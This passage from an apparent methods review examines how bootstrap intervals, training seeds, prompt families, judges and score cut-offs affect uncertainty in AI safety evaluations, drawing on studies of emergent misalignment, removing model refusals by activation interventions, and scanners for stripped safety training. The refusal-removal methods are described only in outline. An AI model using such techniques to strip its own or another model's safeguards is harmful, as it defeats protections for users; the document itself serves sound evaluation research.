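| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 0.09 |

These are errors in a single model's score. In a comparison of two arms, ρ is the correlation between the prompt-level differences, which usually has a different value because difficulty common to both arms cancels. The next table applies the formula to the running example, assuming the 400 prompts come from 40 templates of ten prompts each.

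| Correlation of differences within a template | Standard error | Correct interval | Coverage of the ordinary prompt interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | −7.9 to −2.1 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 2.07 | −9.1 to −0.9 | 84% |
| 0.3 | 2.89 | −10.7 to +0.7 | 69% |
| 1 | 4.74 | −14.3 to +4.3 | 46% |

A correlation of 0.3 reduces coverage here as much as leaving out a run standard deviation of 3 points. It also reduces coverage for the checkpoint-level effect, so a company choosing between two finished models can't ignore it.

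The bootstrap version of the remedy draws whole families with replacement. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) used it in *PRISM* to test interventions that shift a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They counted how often models proposed harmful tool calls (commands to outside software), such as one that filters out job candidates from poor neighbourhoods. Each condition had 800 responses, four for each of 40 scenarios in each of five languages, but the scenarios belonged to only 19 families. If all the responses in a family were perfectly correlated, the correct standard error would be about √(800/19), or 6.5, times the one for 800 independent responses.

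Even a family bootstrap depends on how researchers group requests into families. Bonás and colleagues warn that requests in different families can still share a theme, which would make 19 an overcount too. Some of their results rest on even fewer scenarios. One intervention reduced harmful calls by 22 points in Llama-3.1-8B in Arabic, a language they had not used to build the interventions, but only 11 test scenarios had Arabic translations.

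### Overlapping subsets

Some teams repeat a test on several random subsets of their prompts and treat the spread of the results as a measure of uncertainty. This spread is misleadingly small when the subsets come from one pool, because they share prompts and their results therefore differ less than results from fresh sets of prompts would. Two random subsets of n prompts from a pool of N have n²/N prompts in common on average, which gives their results a correlation of n/N.

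Suppose the team in the example has 800 prompts and tests its six fixed checkpoints on ten random subsets of 400. Each subset's result has a standard error of 1.5 points, but the correlation of 0.5 between results reduces the standard deviation among them to about 1.06. Dividing by √10 gives an apparent standard error of 0.34. The true standard error of the average is 1.11, so a nominal 95% interval based on 0.34 would contain the true difference less than half the time. Using 100 subsets would lower the apparent standard error to about 0.11 but barely change the true one. Using all 800 prompts once is simpler and gives a standard error of 1.06.

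Nadeau and Bengio derived a well-known correction for this problem in *Inference for the Generalization Error* (2003). They considered J random splits of a dataset, each with n₁ items for training and n₂ for testing. If S² is the variance between the J results, the usual formula for the variance of their average is S²/J. They replaced it with

corrected variance = (1/J + n₂/n₁) × S²

The extra term does not shrink as J grows, because more splits do not add data. Retraining on overlapping data makes the true correlation between splits hard to determine, so the correction approximates it by n₂/(n₁ + n₂). For fixed checkpoints, this approximation exactly equals the n/N above if n₁ is the number of prompts left out of each subset. In the example, the correction gives (1/10 + 400/400) × 1.125 = 1.24, and its square root is 1.11, the correct value.

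In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) used six prompt splits to compare two ways of removing a model's refusals. One switches off hundreds of narrow features in the model's activations, and the other shifts the activations along a single direction. In each split, they screened 800 candidate prompts, used some to construct the interventions, and tested on 160 others that the unmodified model had refused. They then pooled the splits and bootstrapped the results, treating each of the 960 combinations of split and prompt as a separate unit.

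The paper's six "seeds" are splits, not training runs, because no model weights changed. The 960 units may include repeated prompts. Six splits with no shared candidates would need a pool of 4,800 candidates. If every split had used the same 160 test prompts, the intervals could be too narrow by a factor of up to √6, or about 2.4.

Some of the results would hold even in this worst case. In one comparison on Gemma-2-9B, the rate of harmful answers was 9.4 points higher with features switched off than with the single direction, with an interval of 7.4 to 11.5. Making that interval 2.4 times as wide gives about 4.5 to 14.5. On Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest feature intervention scored 6.2 points lower on arithmetic, with an interval of −9.8 to −2.5 over 600 questions pooled in the same way. The same widening gives about −15 to +3, so this result could depend on how many questions the splits shared.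 Resampling each prompt together with all its appearances would account for the overlap.

A team that chooses which subset of prompts to report after seeing the results tends to exaggerate the effect. Suppose the 400 prompts cover ten topics with 40 prompts each, and the intervention lowers harmful responses by exactly 5 points in every topic. Each topic's estimate has a standard error of 30/√40 = 4.7 points, and the largest of the ten estimated reductions will be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average. The team would therefore report a reduction of about 12 points in its best topic, with an interval centred on that figure. If the intervention did nothing, there would still be a 22% chance that at least one topic showed a statistically significant improvement. The bootstrap doesn't account for this selection, so the team must either choose the topic in advance or test it again on new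 prompts.

### Repeated responses

Wang splits the variance of a score into two parts. Data noise is the variance between prompts in a model's average score, and prediction noise is the average variance between responses to the same prompt:

total variance = variance of the prompt averages + average variance within prompts

In a comparison, prediction noise and data noise both refer to the difference between the models. In the running example, the total variance of 900 consists of 400 from prediction noise and 500 from data noise, which is made up of the arm-by-prompt and run-by-prompt effects.

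Wang measured data noise and prediction noise for many pairs of models and found that prediction noise was usually larger. On a mathematics test of 500 problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. On a set of programming tasks, it was about a sixth as large for two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. Pairing cancels most of the differences in difficulty between questions, but not the random variation in the responses. The balance could be different for refusals than for mathematics and programming.

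Prompt families make an ordinary prompt-bootstrap interval too narrow, but response noise does not, because it adds to the spread between prompts, which the bootstrap measures. The interval does become too narrow if the team counts repeated responses as extra prompts. Nadaf's main test, for example, had 2,100 responses from three fine-tuned models to prompts in only 83 families. The misalignment rate was 27.7%, and bootstrapping the families gave an interval of 21.3% to 34.6%. Treating the responses as independent would have given about 25.8% to 29.6%, less than a third as wide.

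The opposite mistake is to rerun the same prompts and count only the variation between reruns, which leaves out data noise. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found this mistake in the public ranking for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of 89 computing tasks. The published intervals separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing accounted for the choice of tasks and of the software that connects a model to them, the intervals overlapped in all 16 pairs.

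Lowering the temperature to 0 can turn prediction noise into data noise. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At the normal temperature, the data noise is 1/12 and the prediction noise is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so the prediction noise disappears but the data noise rises to 1/4. The total is still 1/4, and the team can no longer reduce it by averaging several responses.

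Whether a model refuses can vary considerably between responses to the same prompt. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 combinations of seed and temperature. These figures reflect both chance and changes in temperature. For Llama-3.1-8B, labels varied between seeds for 9.5% of prompts at temperature 0 and 19.6% at temperature 1.

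Larsen also found that a single response had the same label as the majority of the 20 responses 92.4% of the time, and concluded that one response per prompt is unreliable. That is a fair conclusion about individual prompts, but a harmful-response rate averages over prompts, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If a single response differs from the majority on 7.6% of prompts, response noise adds a standard error of at most √(0.076/400), or 1.4 percentage points, to the rate of one checkpoint on 400 prompts. An ordinary prompt interval already includes this noise.

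The most unstable prompts were mostly requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics. Measuring how a model handles copyright therefore takes more responses per prompt than measuring its overall rate.

### Wording

Researchers usually test only one of the many ways to write a request. In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) treat the wording as a random draw from all versions with the same meaning, which can differ in their instructions, layout and order of examples. They tested five leading models of the time on three tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the scores varied enough between versions that often no model was clearly best.

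Misalignment tests have a similar weakness. Domingues and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Dickson in which the measured rate of emergent misalignment depended strongly on the answer format the model had to use.

If a team writes five versions of each of its 400 requests, a family bootstrap can account for the variation in wording by resampling the 400 families. But if all the prompts share one system prompt or answer format, the bootstrap misses the effect of that choice, because every resample contains the same wording. It misses the run effect for the same reason. Suppose the intervention's effect varies between equally reasonable formats with a standard deviation of 2 points. With one format and a prompt standard error of 1.5 points, the full standard error is √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5 points, and the prompt interval covers the average effect over formats only 76% of the time. Using five formats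 would reduce the full standard error to about 1.75 points, even without counting the gain from the extra responses.

Estimates of this variation depend heavily on which wordings are treated as equally reasonable. Messing tried several versions of the instructions for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With four versions, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%, and wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the overall estimate. A fifth version left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many answers ran on and were cut off. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%. Messing excluded this version because it no longer tested the same thing, but a less careful team could have used it as its only version.

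### Judges and cut-offs

In Messing's analysis of a safety test, most of the uncertainty came from the judging. Four models produced 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a public safety benchmark. Three judge models then labelled each response under several versions of the instructions. Differences between the judges' average strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the estimated rate, and disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the judges' instructions contributed less than 0.5% on average, but it affected some judges more than others, which added 12.4%. In this analysis and another on political text, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

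More data makes this omission worse. Messing simulated comparing chatbots with one judge and one version of the instructions, and treated the average over three judges and five versions as the correct answer. The usual 95% interval contained the correct answer reasonably often with 100 matches between chatbots, but only 78% of the time with 2,000, as the interval narrowed around the one judge's opinion.

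These figures do not transfer directly to a comparison of two arms. If one judge is 5 points stricter than another on every model, switching to it raises both arms' rates by 5 points and leaves the difference between them unchanged. Disagreement between judges affects the comparison only when they disagree about the effect of the intervention, and Messing's statistical model has no term for judges that disagree about particular models.

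Two of the intervention studies show that judges can disagree widely. Bonás and colleagues had several judges label the responses of Llama-3.1-70B, in which one intervention was meant to suppress harmful tool calls. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.5 disagreed on 59% of 952 responses that contained a possible violation. Every judge's labels showed a reduction, but the estimate ranged from 12 to 39 points depending on the judge.

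In Luo and colleagues' study, the choice of judge reversed the result. When Llama Guard, a safety classifier, scored the answers from Gemma-2-2B, switching off 1,600 features gave a harmful-answer rate 6.0 percentage points higher than the single-direction intervention, with a bootstrap interval of 1.9 to 10.2. Under a second judge, trained to check whether a response carries out the harmful request, the rates were 0.8% for the features and 36.3% for the single direction. The feature intervention had also badly damaged the model's arithmetic, and many of its "unsafe" answers apparently looked harmful without being useful. The Llama Guard interval excluded zero but favored the wrong conclusion, and adding prompts would only have narrowed it.

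High agreement between judges does not guarantee similar compliance rates. Larsen compared two judges on 35,040 responses and found that they chose the same one of three labels 89% of the time, but one judge labelled 1,955 responses as full compliance and the other 2,915, or 49% more. When most responses are clear refusals, judges can agree on nearly all of those and still differ greatly on the harmful responses, which determine the rate.

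Numerical scores also require a cut-off. Studies of emergent misalignment often ask a judge to score alignment from 0 to 100 and count a response as misaligned if it scores below 30. Judges tend to give round scores, and Nadaf's judge used only about ten different values, so many responses can fall exactly on the cut-off. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in misalignment research, reports a model whose misalignment rate was 26.87% if a score of 30 counted as aligned and 42.00% if it counted as misaligned, because about 15% of the responses scored exactly 30. Averaging over the judge's probabilities for each possible score, instead of taking the most likely score, gave a rate of 32.71% under both rules.

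Changing the score cut-off can change the rates without changing the conclusion. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) compares results for 75 training runs at five cut-offs from 20 to 40, using about 509,000 scored responses. At every cut-off, misalignment fell in more than 96% of the runs. The reduction was weaker for the most severe responses, those scoring below 20, so the apparent size of the benefit still depended on the cut-off.

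Whether an interval should include variation between judges depends on the claim, as it does for training runs. If a team defines harm as whatever a named judge labels harmful, that judge is fixed and the interval needs no extra term. But most readers care about harm itself. Averaging several judges reduces the effect of their individual errors but can't remove an error they all share, so the team also needs to check a sample of the labels by hand.

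### When every result is zero

The percentile bootstrap fails when a test finds no harmful responses. Every resample contains only zeros, so the 95% interval is [0, 0] no matter how small the test was.

Nadaf obtained such a result. Removing a small set of directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning lowered the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero, with no misaligned response in any of the 83 prompt families. To find an upper limit, suppose a share q of all families would produce at least one misaligned response in a test like this. The chance of seeing none in 83 independent families is (1 − q)⁸³. Setting this equal to 5% gives

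q = 1 − 0.05^(1/83) = 3.5%

The 3.5% figure is a one-sided 95% upper bound, which can be approximated by dividing 3 by the number of families (3.6%). Treating the 2,100 responses as independent would give a bound of 0.14%, about 25 times lower, but repeated responses to the same prompt provide less information than independent ones. The 3.5% bound also assumes that the families are a random sample of the population, but 8 of the 83 are Betley and colleagues' selected questions. Nadaf's conclusion that the rate fell sharply still holds, because without the intervention the model gave misaligned responses to prompts in 58 of the 83 families.

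In the running example, an arm with no harmful responses to 400 unrelated prompts would have an upper bound of 0.7%. If the prompts came from 40 templates, the bound for templates would be 7.2%.

Very rare events cause a similar problem. Bonás and colleagues trained a classifier to predict unsafe tool calls from a model's activations. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, produced only two unsafe calls in 2,560 test responses, both from one of 11 scenario families. A bootstrap resample of 11 families omits a given family with probability (10/11)¹¹, or 35%, and 3,491 of the 10,000 resamples contained no unsafe call. The team could not calculate their accuracy measure for those resamples and left them out. All the others contained the same two unsafe calls, so even a narrow interval would be little evidence of how well the classifier would recognise a third.

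### When the statistic is the best of several

The percentile method also fails when the reported number is a maximum. The best of ten equally good versions of an intervention, like the best of three checkpoints, looks better than it is. If each version's score has an independent standard error of 1.5 points, the winner's score is too high by 1.54 × 1.5 = 2.3 points on average. Bootstrapping only the winner's results doesn't remove this error. Picking a new winner in every resample increases it, because the winner then benefits from chance in the resampling as well as in the original data, and the interval is centred about 3.3 points too high.

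*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) reports an estimate that fell outside its own bootstrap interval. The paper's scanner, which checks whether someone has removed a model's safety training, runs 16 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts through the model. It measures how many standard deviations apart the harmful and harmless activations lie along a direction fitted to the same 16 pairs, using the layer with the largest separation. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the separation was 8.37, but the 95% bootstrap interval was 3.64 to 7.95.

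Messenger attributes this to the fitting, which makes the reported value too high. That can't fully explain it, because two others of the 14 models had estimates just below their intervals (0.69 against 0.76 to 2.70, and 0.48 against 0.52 to 1.63). Fitting to resampled data may have raised those intervals, as in the example of the ten versions. Either way, percentiles are an unreliable measure of the uncertainty in such a statistic. Messenger recommends reporting the lower end of the interval instead of the estimate. On that basis, only two of the seven models with ordinary instruction training would pass the scanner's threshold of 3.5, compared with six using the original estimates. The lower end is more cautious, but it comes from the same unreliable bootstrap, and a new set of prompt pairs would be a better check.

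Developers can also benefit from luck by privately testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. Messing considers a company that does this with 27 versions of a chatbot in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, as Meta reportedly did with Llama 4. With 4,676 matches between models, the expected gain from luck alone was 45 points on the ranking's Elo scale when people voted and 56 when one judge model with one set of instructions replaced the voters. Averaging over three judges and five sets of instructions reduced the gain to 32. Messing projects that with many more matches per model, it would fall to 10 points for human votes and 7 for the averaged judges, but only to 41 for the single judge.

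## Published comparisons with and without training variation

A few studies trained enough models to analyse the same comparison twice, once with the trained models held fixed and once with the variation between runs included. Some conclusions still held when this variation was included, and others did not. Whether a conclusion held depended mainly on the size of the effect relative to the spread between runs, but also on how the analysis handled having only three or four runs.

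### Gender bias in BERT

The most complete example is the gender-bias comparison by Sellam and colleagues, with 25 runs per arm. They added to each BERT model a component that identifies whom a pronoun refers to, and tested it on template sentences about 60 occupations. Their bias score is the correlation across occupations between the model's gender associations and US labour statistics, so a model that readily links "she" to nurses but not to engineers gets a high score.

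Sellam and colleagues tested an intervention that randomly swaps male and female pronouns in the training text. They trained each of the 25 existing models for another 50,000 steps on the altered text, and they also pretrained 25 new models on it from scratch for two million steps. Pretraining from scratch takes 40 times as many steps, so it is worthwhile only if it brings a clear benefit. The average bias score was 0.192 for the new models and 0.256 for the models with extra training.

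The table shows how the evidence for this difference depends on what the bootstrap resamples. The last column gives the approximate standard error implied by each one-sided p-value, assuming a normal distribution.

| Resampled | Difference in bias score | p-value | Implied standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs only | −0.070 | 0.005 | 0.027 |
| Occupations only | −0.067 | 0.053 | 0.041 |
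| Both | −0.064 | 0.132 | 0.057 |

Analyzing the runs alone would have shown a clear benefit from pretraining on the altered text. With both sources of chance included, the benefit is uncertain. The p-value of 0.132 may be slightly too high, because a crossed bootstrap counts the leftover noise three times. Adding the variances from the first two rows instead gives a p-value of about 0.10, which doesn't change the conclusion.

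Occupations contributed more uncertainty than runs because the study had many runs and a small test. With three runs per arm instead of 25, the standard error from runs alone would be about 0.08, which is larger than the effect.

In a second comparison, extra training on the altered text lowered the original models' average bias score from 0.423 to 0.261, and the reduction remained statistically significant with both sources of variation included (p = 0.001). Individual models scored between 0.1 and 0.7 before the extra training and between 0.0 and 0.4 after it, so a team that compared one original model with the further-trained version of a different one could easily have found an increase in bias. Sellam and colleagues removed much of that variation by comparing each model with its own further-trained version.

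These results are dated. BERT fills in missing words and does not answer requests, so its bias scores cannot be used to estimate how much refusal rates vary in current chatbots. The experiment is still a useful demonstration because it had so many runs.

There appears to be no systematic survey of how many training seeds safety papers use or what their intervals include. This section includes the more recent studies below because they report enough detail to compare the two kinds of analysis, and researchers who report that much are probably more careful than most. The cases show how accounting for training variation can affect a conclusion, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

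### Results that depend on three to five seeds

*Longer Records, Broader Invariance* resampled its five seeds when analyzing four results. The result for households became null only after this resampling. Two others still showed a decline, with intervals from −0.0337 to −0.0101 and from −0.0299 to −0.0069, and the fourth was already null without it. The paper estimates that leaving out the seeds narrows its intervals by about a fifth, but including them made the household interval more than twice as wide. The typical narrowing can therefore be a poor guide to a particular comparison, especially when the effect is close to zero.

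Sweeney's *Commutator Memory* (2026) starts from the fact that training a model on two datasets in opposite orders gives slightly different weights. A formula based on the gradients and curvature of the training losses predicts the difference. Sweeney trained Qwen-3-4B on pairs of preference datasets with DPO, subtracted the predicted difference from the weights, and measured how much this edit closed the gap in test loss between the two orders. A score of 1 means the gap closed completely, and 0 means it did not change.

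There were six pairs of datasets, each with three seeds and ten trials per seed. A flat bootstrap resamples the 30 trials as if they were independent, while a clustered bootstrap resamples the three seeds and keeps each seed's ten trials together.

| Datasets | Interval from resampling trials | Interval from resampling seeds |
|---|---|---|
| FalseQA and FLAN | 0.56 to 0.77 | 0.43 to 0.77 |
| FalseQA and ShareGPT | 0.16 to 0.70 | 0.13 to 0.54 |
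| FalseQA and UltraChat | 0.48 to 0.80 | −0.39 to 0.67 |
| FLAN and ShareGPT | 0.25 to 0.78 | −2.31 to 0.83 |
| FLAN and UltraChat | 0.65 to 0.79 | 0.46 to 0.75 |
| UltraChat and ShareGPT | 0.22 to 0.67 | −0.11 to 0.60 |

All six flat intervals exclude zero, but only three of the clustered ones do. Even those three are weak evidence on their own. A bootstrap that resamples three seeds with replacement has a 1/27 (3.7%) chance of drawing the worst seed all three times. This is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts off at each end, so the lower limit is roughly the average for the worst seed. The interval therefore excludes zero whenever all three seeds have positive averages, which would happen one time in eight if each were equally likely to be positive or negative. Sweeney calls the clustered intervals descriptive because three seeds are too few for formal 95% inference.

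The general finding is better supported than a count of three out of six suggests. The outcome is a ratio with the original gap as its denominator, so a trial with a tiny gap can produce a huge negative value and pull down a seed's average. Medians are less sensitive to such trials. In Sweeney's full set of 12 dataset pairs, the median advantage over a random edit of the same size was positive for all 36 combinations of pair and seed. These are not 36 independent results, because the pairs share datasets, but the pattern suggests that unstable averages caused much of the disagreement between the two bootstraps.

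### A conclusion that survived one analysis but not another

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, trained 60 reward models, which score answers so that developers can reward the better ones in post-training. The models learned from pairs of answers in which one was preferred. Some training labels gave a probability, such as 96%, that the preferred answer was better, instead of marking the preference as certain. The study crossed five training objectives with four kinds of label and used three seeds for each combination.

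Lin and colleagues tested reward models trained with an objective called APLOT, using the same probability for every pair from a given source. The models' scores changed less when an answer's length, tone or formatting was altered, even after adjusting for their smaller scores overall. Crossed-bootstrap intervals were wider than intervals that held the three models fixed, but they still excluded zero. They ran from 0.006 to 0.066 for length and tone and from 0.006 to 0.031 for formatting, measured relative to the usual difference between two answers' scores.

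The t intervals computed from the three seeds are less conclusive, because both include zero. The results for length and tone were 0.021, 0.061 and 0.013, which give an interval of −0.032 to 0.095. The results for formatting were 0.010, 0.027 and 0.021, which give an interval of −0.002 to 0.041. Lin and colleagues also report that the averages stay positive when any one seed is left out, but this adds no evidence because it must be true whenever all three results are positive.

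Their crossed intervals use a stricter confidence level to allow for 15 comparisons, but this does not make up for the small number of seeds. No resample of three seeds can have a lower average than the worst seed, so past that point a stricter level extends the interval only through variation between prompts.

The paper's main finding is more secure. Reward models kept larger differences between preferred and rejected answers when Lin and colleagues left each probability with its original pair than when they shuffled the probabilities among pairs. This advantage appeared in all 15 combinations of objective and seed, and t intervals exclude zero for four of the five objectives. The exception is DARM, whose advantages in the three seeds were 0.023, 0.107 and 0.105. Its t interval is −0.041 to 0.197, while its crossed bootstrap interval, 0.020 to 0.111, excludes zero.

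### Pooling the run variance across conditions

Three runs per arm give a poor estimate of how much runs vary. A study with many conditions can improve the estimate by pooling the run variance across them and adding it to the prompt variance. To do this, an analyst calculates the variance between runs separately within each condition and then averages these variances, giving more weight to conditions with more runs. If condition j has Sⱼ runs with variance s²ⱼ, then

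pooled run variance = Σ(Sⱼ − 1)s²ⱼ / Σ(Sⱼ − 1)

variance of the difference = prompt variance + pooled run variance × (1/S₁ + 1/S₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the numbers of runs in the two arms. The two parts share some leftover noise, which the analyst can subtract once, as in McCullagh's formula.

Suppose the team in the running example also trained three models in each of four other conditions, and the pooled standard deviation was again 3 points. The degrees of freedom rise from 4 to 12, so the critical value of t falls from 2.78 to 2.18. After subtracting the overlap, the interval that includes both runs and prompts narrows from [−12.2, +2.2] to about [−10.7, +0.7]. It narrows only because the extra models give a better estimate of the run variance, since the two arms have no more runs than before.

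The method assumes that runs vary equally in every condition. If the true standard deviation were 5 points in the two conditions being compared and 1 point in the other four, the pooled value would be about 3. A t interval computed from the runs with this pooled value would cover the true difference only about 75% of the time.

Equal variance is often implausible for harmful-response rates. For example, when Nadaf prevented misalignment by removing directions from the model's activations, the rate was zero in every run, so its variance across runs was also zero. The assumption is more plausible for Nadaf's main measure, the log-probability that a model gives to prewritten misaligned answers, because it has no floor at zero.

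### SafeEvo and its 22 runs

The separate runs in *SafeEvo* are more informative than the published prompt interval. The paper identifies a "refusal circuit" in a language model, a small set of neurons that can produce refusals without the model's other neurons of the same type. The intervention restricts safety training to this circuit. The comparison arm applies the same training to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons.

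The table gives the mean harmful-response rate and standard deviation over four seeds per arm. The paper's own intervals come from resampling the 159 prompts. The last column shows t intervals calculated from the reported means and standard deviations.

| Model | Circuit (%) | Random neurons (%) | Reduction (points) | Prompt interval | t interval over runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.48 ± 3.27 | 20.28 ± 6.00 | 14.8 | 11.5 to 18.6 | 6.4 to 23.2 |
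| Qwen-2.5-7B | 11.32 ± 5.51 | 19.81 ± 3.43 | 8.5 | 4.7 to 12.4 | 0.5 to 16.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.35 ± 2.44 | 12.58 ± 7.00 | 7.2 | 3.8 to 10.9 | −1.8 to 16.3 |

Every prompt interval excludes zero by a wide margin. The t intervals are more than twice as wide as these. With the t intervals, the Llama result remains clear, the Qwen interval barely excludes zero, and the Mistral result is uncertain.

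For Llama, the paper also reports a larger group of 18 runs with random neurons. The worst of the four circuit runs had a harmful-response rate of 8.8%, and the best of the random runs had 11.3%, so the groups do not overlap. If the choice of neurons made no difference and the runs were otherwise alike, any four of the 22 runs would be equally likely to be the four safest. There are 7,315 ways to choose four runs from 22, so the chance of this outcome would be 1 in 7,315. The paper reports the larger group for only one of its three models, but even if the team had picked that model after seeing the results for all three, the chance would be at most about 1 in 2,400.

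This calculation requires the 22 runs to be exchangeable, meaning that if the circuit had no effect, any run would have been equally likely to get any of the scores. According to the paper, the four repeated runs in each condition followed an identical recipe and differed only in the training seed, which supports this assumption.

The list of training settings suggests the opposite. Supervised fine-tuning generally used batches of 4 examples, but the Llama circuit run used batches of 16 for 4,960 steps and a checkpoint from after its progress had levelled off. The dataset has 4,948 examples, so the run made 16 passes through it, the same number as the other runs, but would have updated its weights about a quarter as many times.

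The paper refers to this run in the singular, so it is unclear whether the exception applies to one of the four runs or to all of them. If it applies to all four and not to the random runs, the 22 runs are not exchangeable. The lack of overlap would then be strong evidence that the two training recipes produce different harmful-response rates, but it wouldn't show whether the circuit, the batch size or the choice of checkpoint caused the difference. Training more models with the same settings would not separate these explanations.

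The paper lists no such exception for Qwen and Mistral. Their average reduction is 7.9 points, with a t interval of about 2.5 to 13.2. This is evidence that training the circuit helps, though by less than the Llama result suggests.

The four circuit runs may also understate how much the method's results vary. When the team searched the same model several times, the circuits it found overlapped by only 26% on average. If all four runs trained the same circuit, their spread does not include this variation. Another team would have to run its own search, so its results could vary more.

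The repeated runs also cover only the comparison with random neurons. The paper's headline claim is an average 63% reduction in harmfulness relative to ordinary safety training. Each HarmBench rate in that comparison corresponds to a whole number of the 159 prompts, which is consistent with a single run. For Qwen, the advantage over random neurons is 13.8 points in the same table but averages 8.5 points over four seeds. Differences of a few points in the headline comparison could therefore come from the training seed.

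### What the intervals say they cover

Papers differ in how clearly they state the scope of their intervals. Lin and colleagues say that their crossed intervals reflect only the three seeds they observed. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* names the person or household as its main unit of analysis and treats agreement between seeds as a consistency check. *SafeEvo* says that its bootstrap resamples prompts and identifies which results come from several seeds, so a careful reader can tell that its intervals leave out training variation. Latif and colleagues and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* resample only prompts, and readers can infer the same limit from that method.

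Control arms can involve a random choice of their own. Nadaf compared removing misalignment-related directions with removing random ones, which left the misalignment rate almost unchanged at 27.5%. According to a figure note, the random control used a single draw of directions, so its interval reflects variation across prompts but not across draws. *SafeEvo* likewise used one random set of neurons per model when testing the effect of switching neurons off. Switching off the random set raised the harmful-response rate from 32.7% to 64.2% in Qwen but lowered it from 42.1% to 35.2% in Mistral. One draw per model is too few to tell how much of this difference comes from the models and how much from the particular neurons drawn.

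The word "seed" can also make an interval's scope unclear, because some papers use it for a training seed and others for a seed used to sample responses from one finished model. Suppose a team trains one model per arm in the running example and samples each model's answers to the 400 prompts with five different sampling seeds. With the noise assumed earlier, one model's harmful-response rate would vary between repeats with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. Averaging over the five repeats gives the difference between the arms an apparent standard error of 0.8 points and an interval of only ±1.5 points.

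The true standard error for the procedure-level effect would be about 4.6 points, mostly because each arm has only one training run. An interval based on the five repeats would therefore contain that effect only about a quarter of the time.

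## How many training runs, prompts and responses to plan for

Many results in these studies stayed uncertain because each arm had only three or four runs. A team can often foresee this problem before training. If it has a reasonable estimate of how much its runs vary, it can use the formula for the variance of the estimated difference to calculate how many runs and prompts a comparison needs.

### From an effect to a number of runs

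The calculation starts with the smallest effect worth detecting and the power the team wants. Power is the probability that a study gives a statistically significant result when an effect of that size is real. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, an estimate is significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of studies to be significant, the true effect must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. To detect a 5-point reduction in harmful responses with 80% power, the standard error can be at most 5/2.80 = 1.79 points, which is a variance of 3.19.

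In the running example, the run standard deviation is 3 points, so S runs per arm contribute 18/S to the variance. The prompt standard error of 1.5 points contributes another 2.25. The total can be at most 3.19, which leaves 0.94 for the runs and requires at least 20 runs per arm. With 1,600 prompts, the prompt variance drops to 0.56 and 7 runs per arm are enough.

This calculation makes two approximations. It holds the prompt variance constant as the team adds runs, although two thirds of that variance comes from run-by-prompt effects and response noise, which extra runs average out. With the variance components assumed earlier, the full formula for P prompts and one response to each is

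variance = 18/S + 300/P + 1,800/(SP)

This gives 10 runs per arm with 400 prompts, which is half the first answer, and still 7 with 1,600 prompts. The second approximation makes the answer too small because the values 1.96 and 0.84 treat the standard error as known. Using the t distribution instead adds about one run per arm. By the same calculation, the original design with three runs per arm had less than a 30% chance of detecting a 5-point effect.

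The number of runs needed depends heavily on the size of the effect. Detecting a 3-point reduction would take 20 runs per arm with 1,600 prompts, or 57 runs per arm with 400 prompts. Planning for the smallest reduction that would justify using the intervention is safer than planning for the estimate from an earlier small study, because researchers tend to follow up promising results, and those estimates are too large on average.

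Extra runs cannot make up for too few prompt families. In the earlier case of 40 templates, where the intervention works equally well on every prompt from the same template, the arm-by-prompt variance is 300/40 = 7.5. That is more than twice the 3.19 permitted for 80% power, so no number of runs would be enough. The team would need at least 95 templates, however many runs it trained.

### Dividing a budget between runs and prompts

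More prompts reduce the number of runs a team needs, but each run has to answer all of them. If the arm-by-prompt effects are negligible, there is a simple formula for the best balance. Let A be the run variance, C the variance between prompts within a run (run-by-prompt effects plus response noise), c_run the cost of training one model and c_eval the cost of evaluating it on one prompt. An arm with S runs has variance (A + C/P)/S and costs S(c_run + P·c_eval). Multiplying the two removes S:

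variance × cost = A·c_run + C·c_eval + A·P·c_eval + C·c_run/P

Only the last two terms depend on P. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

P = √(C·c_run / (A·c_eval))

The best number of prompts per run therefore does not depend on the total budget. A team with more to spend should train more models and test each on that same number of prompts.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning its 1.7-billion-parameter model took about 4 hours on 4 H100 processors, or 16 GPU-hours. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) prices a GPU-hour at about $3, so a fine-tuning run costs about $48. If generating and judging one response costs 1 cent, a run costs 4,800 times as much as a response. In the running example, A is 9 and C is 900, so the formula gives √(100 × 4,800), or about 700 prompts. If each run also required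 pretraining at about $15,000, the best number would be about 12,000 prompts.

Arm-by-prompt effects raise these numbers, because only adding prompts reduces the variance they contribute. The table gives the cheapest design with 80% power to detect a 5-point difference, based on the full variance formula and still using normal critical values.

| Prompts | Runs per arm | Cost per arm |
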